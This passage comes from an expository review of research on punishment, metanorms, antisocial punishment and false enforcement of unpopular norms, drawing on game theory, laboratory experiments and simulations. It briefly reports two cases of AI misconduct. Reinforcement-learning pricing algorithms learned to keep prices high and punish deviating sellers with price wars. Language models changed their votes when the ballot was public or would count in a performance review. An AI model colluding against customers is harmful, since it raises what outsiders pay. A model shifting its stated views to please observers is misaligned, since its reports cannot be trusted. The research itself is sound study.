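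*Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012) describes the same pattern in a basic model with only defectors and cooperators who punish. The population is stable if everyone punishes and also if everyone defects. The paper also limits each punisher's time and energy, so each violator suffers less when there are many violators. This makes a norm even harder to start. If the lone moralist in the example could punish only three times a round, the nine violators would lose an average of 1 token each.

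The usefulness of the act does matter if violators respond to punishment and the group stays together. Suppose the nine others are reluctant cooperators and the act gives 2 tokens to each other member. A lone cooperator-punisher spends 14 tokens in the first round. From the second round on, all nine comply and the punisher gains 13 tokens a round. After three rounds it is 12 tokens ahead, while the members of a group without a punisher have gained nothing. If the act were useless, the punisher would lose another 5 tokens in each later round and never recover its losses.

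The other main result of the 1992 paper is that punishers can spread from small numbers if the cooperation they force from others benefits them enough to make up for what they lose by punishing. However, Henrich and Boyd point out that punishers cannot rise above a modest frequency this way. One punisher is enough to make the group comply, and each reluctant cooperator ends the three rounds with 25 tokens, while the punisher ends with 12.

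The moralist strategy is the best at protecting an established norm but poor at establishing one, because a lone moralist has to punish more agents than a lone cooperator-punisher does. When one of the reluctant cooperators defects by mistake, the cooperator-punisher spends 1 token to punish it. The moralist spends 9, because it also has to punish the other eight for not punishing the defector.

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* argues that theorists have paid too little attention to the result about ordinary punishers. Many started instead from the moralist result, reasoning that if punishment can stabilise any behaviour, something else must explain why cooperative norms are so common. They looked for that explanation in competition between groups with different norms. In the paper's view, this is premature, since ordinary punishment can already produce substantial cooperation.

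### Whether anyone punishes at every order

The moralist result assumes that agents punish non-punishers. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls this "a questionable assumption about real-world humans", and Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment gives some support to that doubt, since the students in it did not punish second-order free riders. Henrich and Boyd had a similar worry about higher orders of punishment. They accepted the logic of the infinite recursion but wrote that it "seems like a mathematical trick".

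Their own model stops after a fixed number of stages. At stage 0 people cooperate or defect, at stage 1 they can punish defectors, at stage 2 they can punish those who failed to punish at stage 1, and so on. A separate trait governs each stage, so someone may punish non-punishers without punishing defectors. Nobody can punish a failure to punish at the last stage, so if payoffs alone drove behaviour, punishment should disappear there, then at each earlier stage, and finally cooperation should disappear too.

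Henrich and Boyd prevent this by adding a slight tendency to copy the majority. People in the model mostly imitate those who earn more, but they give some weight α to whatever is most common. If p is the share of people with the cooperative or punishing trait at some stage, and Δb is that trait's payoff advantage, then p changes by

p(1 − p)[(1 − α)βΔb + α(2p − 1)],

where β scales the payoff difference to lie between −1 and 1. When the trait is common but slightly costly, the first term in the square brackets is negative and the second is positive.

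Without punishment, conformity can sustain cooperation only if α is above one half. Henrich and Boyd consider this extremely unlikely, because no new practice could then spread, however beneficial. To sustain the punishment of defectors, α only has to exceed about ek/f, where e is the rate of mistakes. With 1 percent mistakes and the costs from the ten-agent example, this threshold is about 0.003. It is low because punishers rarely have to act when nearly everyone cooperates.

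Punishing costs less on average at later stages. In the example, punishing violators costs an agent about 0.09 tokens per round on average, while punishing non-punishers costs about 0.007, because it is needed only when one agent breaks the rule by mistake and another mistakenly fails to punish it. With enough stages, even a very weak tendency to copy the majority can keep agents punishing at the last stage. Punishment at each stage then gives agents a reason to punish at the stage before it.

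A small amount of conformity could therefore also sustain the punishment of non-punishers in a version of Axelrod's game with separate traits for the two kinds of punishment. But artificial agents will tend to conform only if their design or training makes them do so. Conformity also supports whatever norm is common, whether or not it is useful.

### The folk theorem

The folk theorem is a closely related result in game theory about repeated games, in which the same players meet repeatedly. If players care enough about future rounds, almost any combination of average payoffs can result from an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. The payoffs only have to be feasible and better for each player than the worst outcome the others can force on them.

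The last requirement is weak. In the ten-agent example with the useless act, the other nine can hold an agent down to −27 tokens a round by punishing it every time. Performing the act leaves it with −5, which is worse than the zero everyone would get without the norm but better than −27, so the theorem allows it.

Stricter versions of the theorem also require that players have a reason to carry out their threats once someone has deviated. Punishing those who do not punish gives them one. Henrich and Boyd trace this recursive method to a 1986 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin and to Boyd and Richerson. It can work with very little patience. If the ten agents punish a non-punisher one round later, an agent that spares a violator saves 1 token now and loses 24 in the next round. An agent will therefore punish as long as it values a token in the next round at more than about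 4 percent of a token now.

The theorem assumes that players compare whole courses of action, while Boyd and Richerson's agents carry fixed strategies that spread or die out. Both arguments establish which outcomes could last, but not which one a group will reach.

### The electric-shock society and "Tolerate Tolerance"

In his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", the writer Scott Alexander imagines a country where every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks. Citizens must also unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks out against it or fails to enforce it. Every citizen hates the system, but it survives because each expects the others to enforce it. Alexander admits that this extreme example is contrived.

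The example works even if agents miss most events. Suppose each of the ten agents sees any given event with probability q, and can punish a non-punisher only after seeing both the violation and the failure to punish it. An agent then loses an expected 27q tokens for skipping the act and 24q² for sparing a violator. Agents keep performing the act if q is above about 0.19, and they keep punishing if q is above about 0.20. If each punishment took 300 tokens instead of 3, agents would keep punishing even at a q of about 0.02. A severe enough penalty, such as death in Alexander's country, can make up for patchy observation.

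Shared expectations are much harder to replace. An agent in the example gains by joining the enforcers only if it expects at least four others to do the same. If all ten came to believe that enforcement would stop tomorrow, each would do best to stop, and the belief would prove correct. Alexander stipulates that tradition has made everyone expect enforcement, and most of the argument depends on this assumption. The ban on speaking out protects the expectation, because citizens cannot safely find out how many others would also like to stop. The example does not explain how such a country could arise, but later research on unpopular norms addresses that question.

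The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to ordinary communities in a 2009 essay, "Tolerate Tolerance". He accepts that cooperation needs some punishment of defection, and sees no great problem with thinking less of people for their own mistakes. But he considers it far more dangerous to think less of people for refusing to condemn someone else, since this "can lock an equilibrium in place even if it's harmful to everyone involved". He reminds himself not to demand that his allies judge others as harshly as he does.

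Disapproval is a much milder penalty than death, but it can still be enough to make members condemn an offender, because condemning can also cost very little. If condemning costs 0.1 tokens and disapproval from each of eight colleagues costs 0.02, a member who stays silent saves 0.1 tokens but loses 0.16. This pressure depends on colleagues noticing the silence and treating it as leniency. A silent member may simply not have seen the offence, so lenient members can sometimes avoid disapproval by saying nothing, until the group begins to demand open statements. The pressure also requires that colleagues agree on what deserves condemnation and that members who dislike the pressure cannot easily leave.

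Yudkowsky's advice also brings back the second-order free-rider problem. It weakens both harmful and useful norms, and a group that follows it needs another way to reward its enforcers.

### Testing for norms among artificial agents

If punishment can hold many different behaviours in place, groups that start out alike should sometimes end up with different norms. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, make this part of their definition of a norm and propose three tests for any group of agents:

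1. Does the behaviour become more uniform across the group?
2. Does the uniformity disappear when agents can no longer reward or punish one another?
3. Does the group settle on different behaviours when the experiment runs many times under similar conditions?

The second test rules out uniformity that comes from the surroundings. For example, animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the same pool without any norm requiring it. Behaviour that persists after rewards and punishments end can still count as a norm if those incentives maintained it earlier in the same community, since agents may have internalised it.

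The third test rules out social pressure that leads every group to the same behaviour. Anagnou and Salge's example is the race for speed between high-frequency trading firms. A dedicated cable cut the round trip for signals between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Each firm's speed puts pressure on the others, but no firm can punish another for being fast, so every such market moves towards the greatest speed that technology allows. Anagnou and Salge contrast this with sharecropping in India. In a survey of more than 300 villages, almost everyone in a village divided the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

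An outcome passes the third test only if groups reach it from similar starting points, so stability alone is not enough. The test excludes many outcomes that the folk theorem allows. Alexander's electric-shock society, for example, could be stable and still fail if no population ever arrived at it.

Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025), in *Normative Feeling*, had already compared punishment with competition in a simulation. A hundred agents took turns eating from a shared supply of food that grew back over time. Each agent had an evolving appetite and an evolving limit on how much it would tolerate others eating, and its mood could shift both. In the punishment condition, an agent checked what the previous ten agents had eaten and punished those above its limit. Each punishment took 0.6 units of energy from the target and 0.06 from the punisher. Agents without energy died, and those with plenty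 reproduced. In the competition condition, agents affected one another only by eating the food. Anagnou and colleagues ran each condition 1,000 times for 2,000 steps and measured how much the amounts eaten varied:

| | At the start | Competition | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average variance within a run | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| Variance between the averages of different runs | – | 0.002 | 0.038 |

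Under competition, every population ended up eating as much as it could. Under punishment, agents within a run became more alike than at the start, but different runs settled at different levels of consumption, across the whole range. Only some of these populations ate little enough to avoid the collapses that followed overeating under competition, so punishment sustained wasteful consumption as well as careful consumption.

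The norms in these runs were loose. The variance within a population was still twice the variance between populations, so agents that shared a norm often differed from one another more than the norms did. The agents also punished only overeating and never a failure to punish, so the simulation shows that ordinary punishment can produce several stable outcomes but does not test the moralist strategy. To test a metanorm directly, researchers would switch off only the punishment of non-punishers and check whether agents stopped punishing violators.

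Pricing algorithms are an example closer to commercial use. The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) let reinforcement-learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. According to Anagnou and Salge, the algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish deviations with temporary price wars. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the algorithms arrived at a range of prices.

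Keeping prices high is successful cooperation for the sellers, but customers pay more and benefit from the lower prices when cooperation breaks down into a price war. A norm can therefore serve every member of a group and still harm people outside it. The algorithms used price wars to punish sellers for deviating from the high price, but Calvano and colleagues did not show them punishing a seller for staying out of a price war, which a metanorm would require.

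## Antisocial punishment and retaliation against enforcers

In Axelrod's model and in Boyd and Richerson's, agents punish only those that broke the rule and never retaliate when punished. In laboratory games, however, some people pay to punish group members who contributed generously, and many retaliate against whoever punished them. If either behavior is common, a rule that pushes everyone to punish can do more harm than good.

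### Punishment of cooperators in 16 cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The payoffs matched the worked example, with each token spent on punishment taking three from the target, and nobody learned who had punished them. They called punishment antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

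Antisocial punishment was lightest in Boston and heaviest in Muscat, and it varied far more across the cities than students' punishment of free riders, which differed only modestly. In some cities, students punished people who had matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as they punished free riders.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
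| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower average contributions (rank correlation −0.90).

Antisocial punishment weakens the incentive to contribute. To cancel the 12-token gain from free riding, punishment has to cost free riders at least 12 tokens more than it costs contributors. If both lose the same amount, free riding is still more profitable. In cities with more antisocial punishment, free riders raised their contributions less for each punishment point they received.

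Low contributions may also lead to antisocial punishment. Cities with heavy antisocial punishment had lower contributions in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The definition of antisocial punishment may add to the correlation, since it includes cases where a player who gives nothing punishes another who gives nothing, and such pairs are more common where contributions are low. But the pattern also appears among groups within the same city. After adjusting for city and first-round contributions, Herrmann and colleagues found that each extra point of antisocial punishment went with about 1.3 fewer tokens contributed in later rounds, while each extra point spent punishing free riders went with about 0.5 more.

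Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law is weaker and where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. Peer punishment therefore seems to work worst where institutions are weak, which casts doubt on the idea that it can substitute for them.

### Why people punish cooperators

Revenge is the best-documented motive. Cinyabuguma and colleagues found that, in two earlier experiments, people who had been punished in the previous round accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the money spent on punishing a group's highest contributor. They did not know who had punished them and apparently guessed that it was the high contributors. In Fehr and Gächter's data, the highest contributor received 32 percent of all punishment points in fixed groups but only 8.5 percent in groups reshuffled every round, where the original punisher was usually in a different group by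 then.

Some of this revenge may be meant to deter future punishment. People punished top contributors less in the last round of the longer experiment, when there was nothing left to deter, but not in the last round of the shorter one.

Rivalry is another motive. At a ratio of 3:1, a player who spends 1 token to take 3 from someone gains 2 tokens on that person. In a group of four, the player also falls 1 token behind each of the two bystanders, and so keeps pace with the average of the other three. The same punishment would put the player ahead in a pair but behind the others' average in a group larger than four. Cinyabuguma and colleagues counted punishment as spiteful when someone punished both high and low contributors in the same round. This accounted for 37 to 53 percent of the spending on punishing top contributors, though much of it came from people who also fitted the revenge pattern.

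Some people may also dislike those who do more than their share, because generous members make the rest look bad. One participant told Cinyabuguma and colleagues that he had punished high contributors out of disdain for their "goody goody" behaviour. A related explanation is conformity. Where most members contribute little, a generous member deviates, and punishing that person would count as enforcing a norm under Axelrod's definition. Neither explanation fits very well with Herrmann and colleagues' finding that, in most cities, antisocial punishment was lighter the more the target had contributed.

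Finally, between 13 and 21 percent of the spending on punishing top contributors fitted neither revenge nor spite, and Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that it came from confusion, resentment or amusement. Artificial agents can punish cooperators without any of these feelings. A program may retaliate after every loss, a designer may reward an agent for outscoring others, or a faulty record may list a contributor as a defector.

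### How retaliation weakens enforcement

Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, tested retaliation by adding a second punishment stage to each round. Players learned who had punished them and could then punish only those people. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish. An earlier version of the study, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), reports that contributions declined over time both in fixed groups and among strangers.

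In the worked example, a little retaliation is enough to deter punishment. A player who spends 2 tokens on punishment and makes a defector reform would gain 8 tokens in the next round. If the defector first spends 2 tokens on revenge, the punisher loses another 6, which brings the total loss to 8 and cancels the gain. If the threat of revenge works, the defector spends nothing, because nobody punishes and there is nobody to retaliate against.

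A metanorm can in principle overcome the threat of retaliation, because many members fine an agent for not punishing, while only the violator retaliates. In the ten-agent example, an agent that spared a violator saved 1 token and lost 24. If the violator takes 3 tokens from each agent that punishes it, sparing it saves 4 tokens, still far less than the 24 lost. For this to work, though, each agent must see any given event with a probability above about 0.41, compared with 0.20 without retaliation.

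### When every strategy can punish

In many evolutionary models, cooperators can punish defectors but nobody can punish cooperators. Rand and Nowak (2011) removed this restriction in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*. Their agents play a single game in random groups and know nothing about one another beforehand. An agent can cooperate, defect or stay out as a loner. Loners receive a fixed payoff, which is more than a group of defectors earns but less than a group of cooperators earns.

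Without punishment, the three behaviours replace one another in a cycle. Defectors exploit cooperators, loners then do better than defectors, and cooperators do better than loners. If cooperators can punish defectors and no other punishment is possible, the cycle stops at cooperation.

In the full model, an agent may punish any combination of cooperators, defectors and loners, which makes 24 strategies. Loners can now punish cooperators and so keep them from spreading, and defectors can do the same to loners. Rand and Nowak averaged the results over 100,000 random settings of the payoffs:

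| Punishment allowed | Average share of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Cooperators may punish defectors | 87% |
| Anyone may punish anyone | 34% |

Cooperation exceeded one half in fewer than 2 percent of the settings with the full set of strategies. It was highest where the public good was valuable and punishment was nearly harmless. This resembles Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise any behaviour. Here, however, punishment protects each strategy from its competitors, and agents do not punish non-punishers.

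Most of the antisocial punishment comes from loners, and selection favours cooperation again if defectors can punish cooperators but loners cannot. Removing the loner option altogether does not help, because defectors that punish cooperators then become the most common strategy. In two online experiments by Rand and Nowak, people who chose to stay out of an optional game contributed less when they had to play, and they punished high contributors more. Rand and Nowak note that the data have other possible explanations. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) also excludes no strategy in advance. In its model, agents can come to coordinate their punishment of defectors, but coordinated punishment of cooperators can undermine cooperation under some conditions.

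### Reputation

Agents in Rand and Nowak's model cannot learn who punishes whom before they choose how to act. Hilbe and Traulsen (2012) make this possible in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders*. In their model, one agent (the donor) can give up some payoff to provide another (the recipient) with a benefit b. The recipient can then give up γ to punish the donor. It may punish only donors that refused to help, only donors that helped, all donors or none.

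With probability λ, the donor knows the recipient's habits in advance. Some donors always help and some never do. Opportunists who know the recipient's habits help if the recipient punishes only refusals, and refuse otherwise. When they know nothing about the recipient, some opportunists help by default and others refuse.

Suppose a recipient who punishes only refusals meets an opportunist of the kind that refuses by default. If the donor knows the recipient's reputation, the recipient gains b. If not, the donor refuses and the recipient pays γ to punish it. Punishing refusals therefore pays on average if λb > (1 − λ)γ, or

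λ > γ / (γ + b).

Hilbe and Traulsen derive the same threshold for large populations. With b = 4 and γ = 1, donors need to know the recipient's reputation only 20 percent of the time. Above the threshold, agents in the simulations soon learned to punish only refusals, and most donors began to help. Antisocial punishment gives a recipient no such advantage, because no opportunist helps in order to avoid it.

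When λ is zero, hardly anyone helps. With almost no helpers to punish, being willing to punish them doesn't lower a player's payoff, so this willingness can become common by chance. Hilbe and Traulsen suspect that antisocial punishment arises in models like Rand and Nowak's because those models assume anonymity.

Responsible punishment also survived when every punished donor retaliated. The punisher then loses as much as the donor, which was 3 in the main simulations, and the threshold given by the formula rises from 0.20 to about 0.43.

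These results depend on the pairwise set-up, in which the recipient gives up some of its payoff to punish and personally receives the help that its reputation brings. In a larger group, everyone shares the benefit. Hilbe and Traulsen found that reputation can still work in this case, but the threshold rises with group size. They also note that spite does best among anonymous agents in small groups where punishing lowers the punisher's payoff only slightly. Many laboratory experiments have all these features, so they may make people look more spiteful than they are.

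### Free riders among antisocial punishers

Antisocial punishers have their own free-rider problem, because defectors that punish cooperators give up some of their payoff to do so and end up worse off than defectors that don't punish. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, found that this disadvantage can save cooperation when agents interact only with fixed neighbours.

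In the model, each agent on a square grid plays in overlapping groups of five with its neighbours and tends to copy neighbours that earn more. Each agent follows one of four strategies: cooperate without punishing, defect without punishing, cooperate and punish defectors, or defect and punish cooperators. Both kinds of punisher face the same costs and impose the same fines.

When contributions are multiplied by 3.8, cooperators survive without punishment by forming clusters, and antisocial punishers almost never last. When the multiplier is 3.0, cooperators need punishment to survive, but in a direct contest, cooperators who punish lose to defectors who punish, whatever the fine and the cost of punishing.

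Adding ordinary defectors can reverse this outcome. Suppose punishing lowers an agent's payoff by up to 0.36 per group, and two of the agent's four group-mates are cooperators. A punishing defector then loses 0.18 by punishing them, while an ordinary defector avoids this loss and is fined the same amount. Ordinary defectors therefore replace punishing defectors near cooperators. Punishing cooperators then replace the ordinary defectors, and a thin layer of ordinary defectors keeps moving outwards ahead of them. In one test, a small cluster of punishing cooperators with such a layer took over the grid, while a much larger cluster without one shrank.

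This works only if punishers lose a fairly large amount of payoff when they punish, because ordinary defectors get their advantage by avoiding that loss. If the loss is smaller, three strategies can replace one another across the grid in an indefinite cycle, or antisocial punishers can win. If the loss is too large relative to the fine, cooperators die out.

The rescue can also depend on luck. In a population of 640,000 agents, punishing cooperators nearly disappeared before one surviving cluster began to grow. The effect does not occur when agents meet at random, so there is little reason to expect it on open platforms where agents constantly meet strangers. Hilbe and Traulsen's result is more relevant there if agents have lasting identities and others can look up how they have punished before.

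### Does a second round of punishment help?

One remedy for misused punishment is to let others punish the people who misuse it. In an experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues, students could do this every third round, but the records they saw did not show whom anyone had punished, so they could not directly identify their own punishers.

Punishment of the highest contributors fell over time and stopped by the last round. It did not stop in comparable experiments without the second stage. But students also became less willing to punish low contributors after being punished for doing so. The published version of the study reports less punishment of high contributors, offset by a new kind of misdirected punishment at the second stage.

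The total cost of punishment depended on whose records students saw. When they saw only the records of their own group of four, each person lost an average of 1.47 experimental dollars a round to punishment across both stages, about the same as the 1.39 to 1.64 in the one-stage experiments. When they saw the records of all 16 people in the session and could not tell who was in their own group, the average loss was 1.03, probably because revenge was harder to target.

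Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, more systematically varied what players could see. They ran five versions of the game with 120 students in Rennes, in fixed groups of four over 20 rounds. In every version except the baseline, students saw some or all of the earlier punishment and then had another chance to punish anyone.

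| Version | What players learn about earlier punishment | Punishment stages | Average contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revenge | Who punished the others, but not who punished them | 2 | 16.17 |
| Baseline | No names | 1 | 15.49 |
| Full information | Who punished whom | 2 | 10.59 |
| Six-stage | Who punished whom, after every stage | 5 | 9.93 |
| Revenge only | Who punished them | 2 | 7.21 |

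Letting players identify their own punishers lowered contributions sharply, whether or not they could also see how the others had behaved. Letting them see and punish other people's enforcement raised contributions slightly, but not significantly. Each version had only six groups, and groups with full information averaged from 3.4 to 16.5 tokens, so the exact averages are not very reliable.

Unlike the students in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, those in Rennes did punish non-punishers. With full information and in the no-revenge version, people who had punished less than average received more punishment at the next stage and then punished more in the following round, as they should under a working metanorm. The difference may be because the Rennes students could see a particular free rider and who had just let that person off, while the other students saw only totals for three rounds.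 When players knew only who had punished them, those punished at the second stage punished less in the next round.

More stages allowed feuds to develop. In one round of the six-stage version, one player contributed 12 tokens and another nothing. The contributor gave the free rider 5 punishment points, and the free rider gave 1 back. The contributor then gave 3 more, the free rider 2, and the contributor another 2. Players in this version assigned 4.1 points per round on average, compared with 1.5 in the baseline. They earned less than the 20 tokens each would have received if nobody had contributed or punished. Some seem to have saved their punishment for the last stage, when nobody could retaliate.

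Full information does not always lead to this, since it helped Kamei and Putterman's groups when they also had reminders of past conduct. In the Rennes experiment, the computer shuffled players' labels after every round, so nobody could build a reputation as a fair enforcer or a vengeful free rider. This difference may explain the conflicting results, though no experiment discussed here varied only the shuffling. This explanation agrees with Hilbe and Traulsen's model, in which punishing responsibly benefits the punisher only if others know about it.

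A second stage is therefore most likely to discipline bad enforcers when members can see what kind of conduct each enforcer punishes, that record lasts from round to round, and targets cannot tell who punished them. It is most likely to encourage feuds when targets learn little except who punished them, or when they can keep retaliating against one another within a round and their records don't carry over to the next. Groups can also forbid antisocial punishment from the start. In Ertan, Page and Putterman's (2005) *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?*, groups voted on whom members could punish, and none ever voted to allow punishment of high contributors.

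Hiding enforcers from their targets is harder under a metanorm, because members can punish non-punishers only if they know who failed to punish, and that also tells them who did. The no-revenge version dealt with this by showing each punishment to everyone except its target, but students who had been punished still tended to punish whoever had punished others heavily, apparently guessing that the same person had punished them. Artificial agents that can message one another would not need to guess, because any witness could tell the target who had punished it.

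## How groups come to enforce norms few members want, and how standards escalate

Punishing non-punishers can keep a harmful norm going, but it does not explain how a group came to have the norm. In the ten-agent example, five agents had to start enforcing together, and none had a reason to go first. Those five should be hard to find when nearly everyone dislikes the norm. Yet sociologists have built a simulation in which five supporters among 1,000 agents can lead almost all the others to obey and enforce a norm they privately reject.

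The norm in that simulation stays the same, whereas in a purity spiral the standard keeps rising because members compete to enforce it and punish ever smaller deviations. A purge may involve both processes, but a group can also be stuck with a fixed norm for a long time without escalation. Researchers know more about how groups get stuck this way than about how standards escalate.

### How a few supporters can start a cascade

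In Hans Christian Andersen's story, people praise the emperor's non-existent clothes for fear of looking stupid. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) asked why people would also pressure others to praise the clothes.

Each of their 1,000 agents either supports a norm or opposes it. The supporters are true believers, who always comply. The opponents, or disbelievers, have a conviction S between 0 and 0.38, and enough pressure can make them comply. Every agent sees only its eight neighbours on a grid. Let E be the share of neighbours pressing for compliance minus the share pressing for deviance. Then

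- a disbeliever complies if E > S
- a disbeliever also presses others to comply if E > S + 0.125, where 0.125 is the cost of enforcing
- an agent that acts on its own belief presses others to do the same if S × W > 0.125, where W is the share of its neighbours acting against that belief and S is 1 for true believers.

The second rule produces false enforcement, which means punishing violations of a norm one privately rejects, in order to look sincere or stay safe. Convictions are spread evenly, so the rules give these proportions:

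| Neighbours pressing for compliance (none against) | Disbelievers who comply | Disbelievers who also enforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 of 8 | 66% | 33% |
| 3 of 8 | 99% | 66% |
| 4 of 8 | 100% | 99% |

At the start, everyone acts on their own belief and nobody enforces. Suppose three neighbouring true believers see mostly deviance and begin to enforce. A disbeliever that borders all three will probably comply and enforce too. Disbelievers further out then have three enforcing neighbours, and enforcement spreads across the grid in the same way. Disbelievers can push back under the third rule, but even the firmest does so only when at least three of its neighbours already comply. A true believer stops enforcing once fewer than two of its neighbours deviate, but by then the disbelievers are enforcing the norm on one another.

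In a simulation by Centola and colleagues, five true believers in a cluster were enough to produce near-universal compliance among 995 disbelievers, but the same five had no effect when scattered at random. Adding an equal number of equally convinced disbelievers did not stop the cascade. When the agents' decisions included some randomness, cascades could start without any true believers.

### What agents can see of the group

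The cascade depends on agents seeing only a small part of the population. If every agent can see every other, five true believers exert a pressure of only 0.005, and no disbeliever enforces at a pressure below 0.125. In this version, a cascade started only when true believers made up about a third of the population. When agents see only their neighbors, a disbeliever next to three believers sees considerable support for the norm, although 99.5 percent of the population opposes it.

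Links to distant agents also help prevent cascades. Centola and colleagues found that replacing up to about 1 percent of local links with random ones made little difference, but above 10 percent no cascades occurred. On the regular grid, two agents that are near each other but not adjacent can have three neighbours in common, so an enforcing neighbourhood can put enough pressure on the next one to make it enforce too. Random links reduce this overlap. If only one shared neighbour remains, its pressure may make an agent comply but cannot make it enforce.

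Wider visibility helps much less once everyone enforces the norm. Agents see behaviour but not beliefs, so even an agent that could observe the whole population would see everyone appear to support the norm.

Local contact may also work differently among friends than among the simulated agents, which never confide in one another. Centola and colleagues cite a study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives whose members overestimated support for the dietary rules. Members judged that support more accurately where interaction was more local, because people were more willing to admit their lapses to friends.

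The norm can be weaker when more agents believe in it. True believers enforce it only when they see enough deviance, so when they are numerous and scattered, they leave small pockets of disbelievers alone. False enforcers respond to pressure and keep enforcing the norm even when everyone already complies.

For the same reason, a successful norm can collapse if disbelievers come to accept it. In one version, agents that had falsely enforced the norm for long enough began to believe in it. By step 80 of a typical run, everyone but the original believers was enforcing. The disbelievers with the weakest convictions converted first, then stopped enforcing because they no longer had any disbelief to hide. This eased the pressure on the rest. Enforcement collapsed around step 560, and by step 600 two-thirds of the population had stopped complying.

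None of these agents punishes another for failing to punish. The same kind of pressure makes them comply with the norm and, if it is strong enough, enforce it. Centola and colleagues justify this by arguing that people who comply insincerely are afraid of being found out, so they enforce the norm to look like true believers. The simulation assumes that motive, so evidence for it has to come from studies of people.

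### Preference falsification and false enforcement

The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when social pressure leads people to publicly express preferences they do not hold. His 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, which Centola and colleagues cite, applies the idea to the Soviet Union. Citizens pretended to support the regime partly because they feared that their neighbours would denounce them, and many of those neighbours were pretending for the same reason.

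Kuran also pointed out that such support can disappear very quickly. Once a few people say what they think, each new dissenter makes it easier for others to follow. False enforcement makes such a collapse less likely, since the first person to speak out may be attacked by people who privately agree with them.

Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tested whether people enforce norms they don't privately support. They gave 52 students three cups of non-alcoholic wine from the same bottle, one of them spoiled with vinegar. Each student first saw the ratings of four other tasters, all simulated by a computer, who praised one of the two identical wines and, on average, rated the other below even the one with vinegar. About 53 percent of the students went along and rated the criticized wine lower than the praised one. A last simulated taster then dissented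 and rated the two the same.

The students next graded one another's ability as tasters. Those who had gone along with the group graded the dissenter below the conformists if everyone would see the grades, but above them if the grades were secret. Students who had not gone along favoured the dissenter in both cases. Students learned whether their grades would be public only after they had rated the wines, so the difference between public and secret grades cannot come from how they rated the wines.

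A second experiment replaced the wine with a deliberately meaningless passage by the physicist Alan Sokal, presented as the work of a Harvard philosopher. Students gave the passage an average grade of 1.56 in private and 2.73 in public after four others had praised it, on a scale where an A counts as 4. Students who praised it graded the lone critic below the other conformists in public, but graded the critic and the conformists about equally in private.

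These are mild forms of enforcement. The students lost nothing by criticizing, they were among strangers, and nobody would have punished them for grading everyone equally. The effect also seems to require some uncertainty. In a small pilot, the simulated group praised wine containing vinegar more highly than unspoiled wine, and the students disagreed. Stronger pressure might have changed their answers, but Willer and colleagues did not test this.

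### When enforcement looks sincere

False enforcement is useful only if it convinces others. In a third experiment by Willer and colleagues, 45 students read about someone who had publicly praised the Sokal passage and then rated the competence of the others. The students guessed that he privately liked the passage more if he rated a critic of it lower than a fellow admirer (7.73 on a ten-point scale) than if he rated both equally (6.31).

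Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, found that this depends on whether anyone has asked for an opinion. Their 509 participants read about six students discussing a ban on alcohol on campus. Five opposed the ban in public and one supported it. It then came out that another student had secretly supported the ban too, and that the open supporter claimed to know who it was. Participants rated how likely it was, from 1 to 10, that a particular student was the secret supporter:

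| Situation | Criticised the open supporter | Did not criticise |
|---|---|---|
| The organiser asked for an opinion | 4.62 | 6.74 |
| Nobody asked | 6.02 | 3.83 |

A student who spoke up without being asked looked as if he had something to hide, but when students were asked, those who declined to criticise looked worse than those who did. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan conclude that people may often fail to enforce norms because they fear attracting suspicion.

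A metanorm that obliges members to punish offenders probably works like asking them where they stand, because they can no longer stay silent without seeming to side with the offender. Someone who privately rejects the norm is then safer enforcing it. Metanorms may therefore encourage false enforcement both by punishing silence and by making enforcement look less suspicious.

Language models also conform more when others can see their answers. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2026 experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models took part in a simulated meeting about questions with no correct answer. The models heard others argue for the opposite option, then voted. They switched sides more often if the ballot was named, if the vote would count in a performance review, or if they would keep working with the same colleagues. Five of the six models conformed in this way. The experiment did not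 test whether they would also criticise a dissenter.

### People punish more when others do

False enforcers also influence people who have no wish to look sincere. In *Conditional punishment* (Li, Molleman and van Dolder, 2020), 999 people played a single two-person game in which they could spend up to 10 points on punishing a partner who defected. Each point spent took 3 from the partner. About half could vary their punishment with how heavily an earlier group had punished defectors. That group had no effect on their earnings, and nobody would punish them for leniency.

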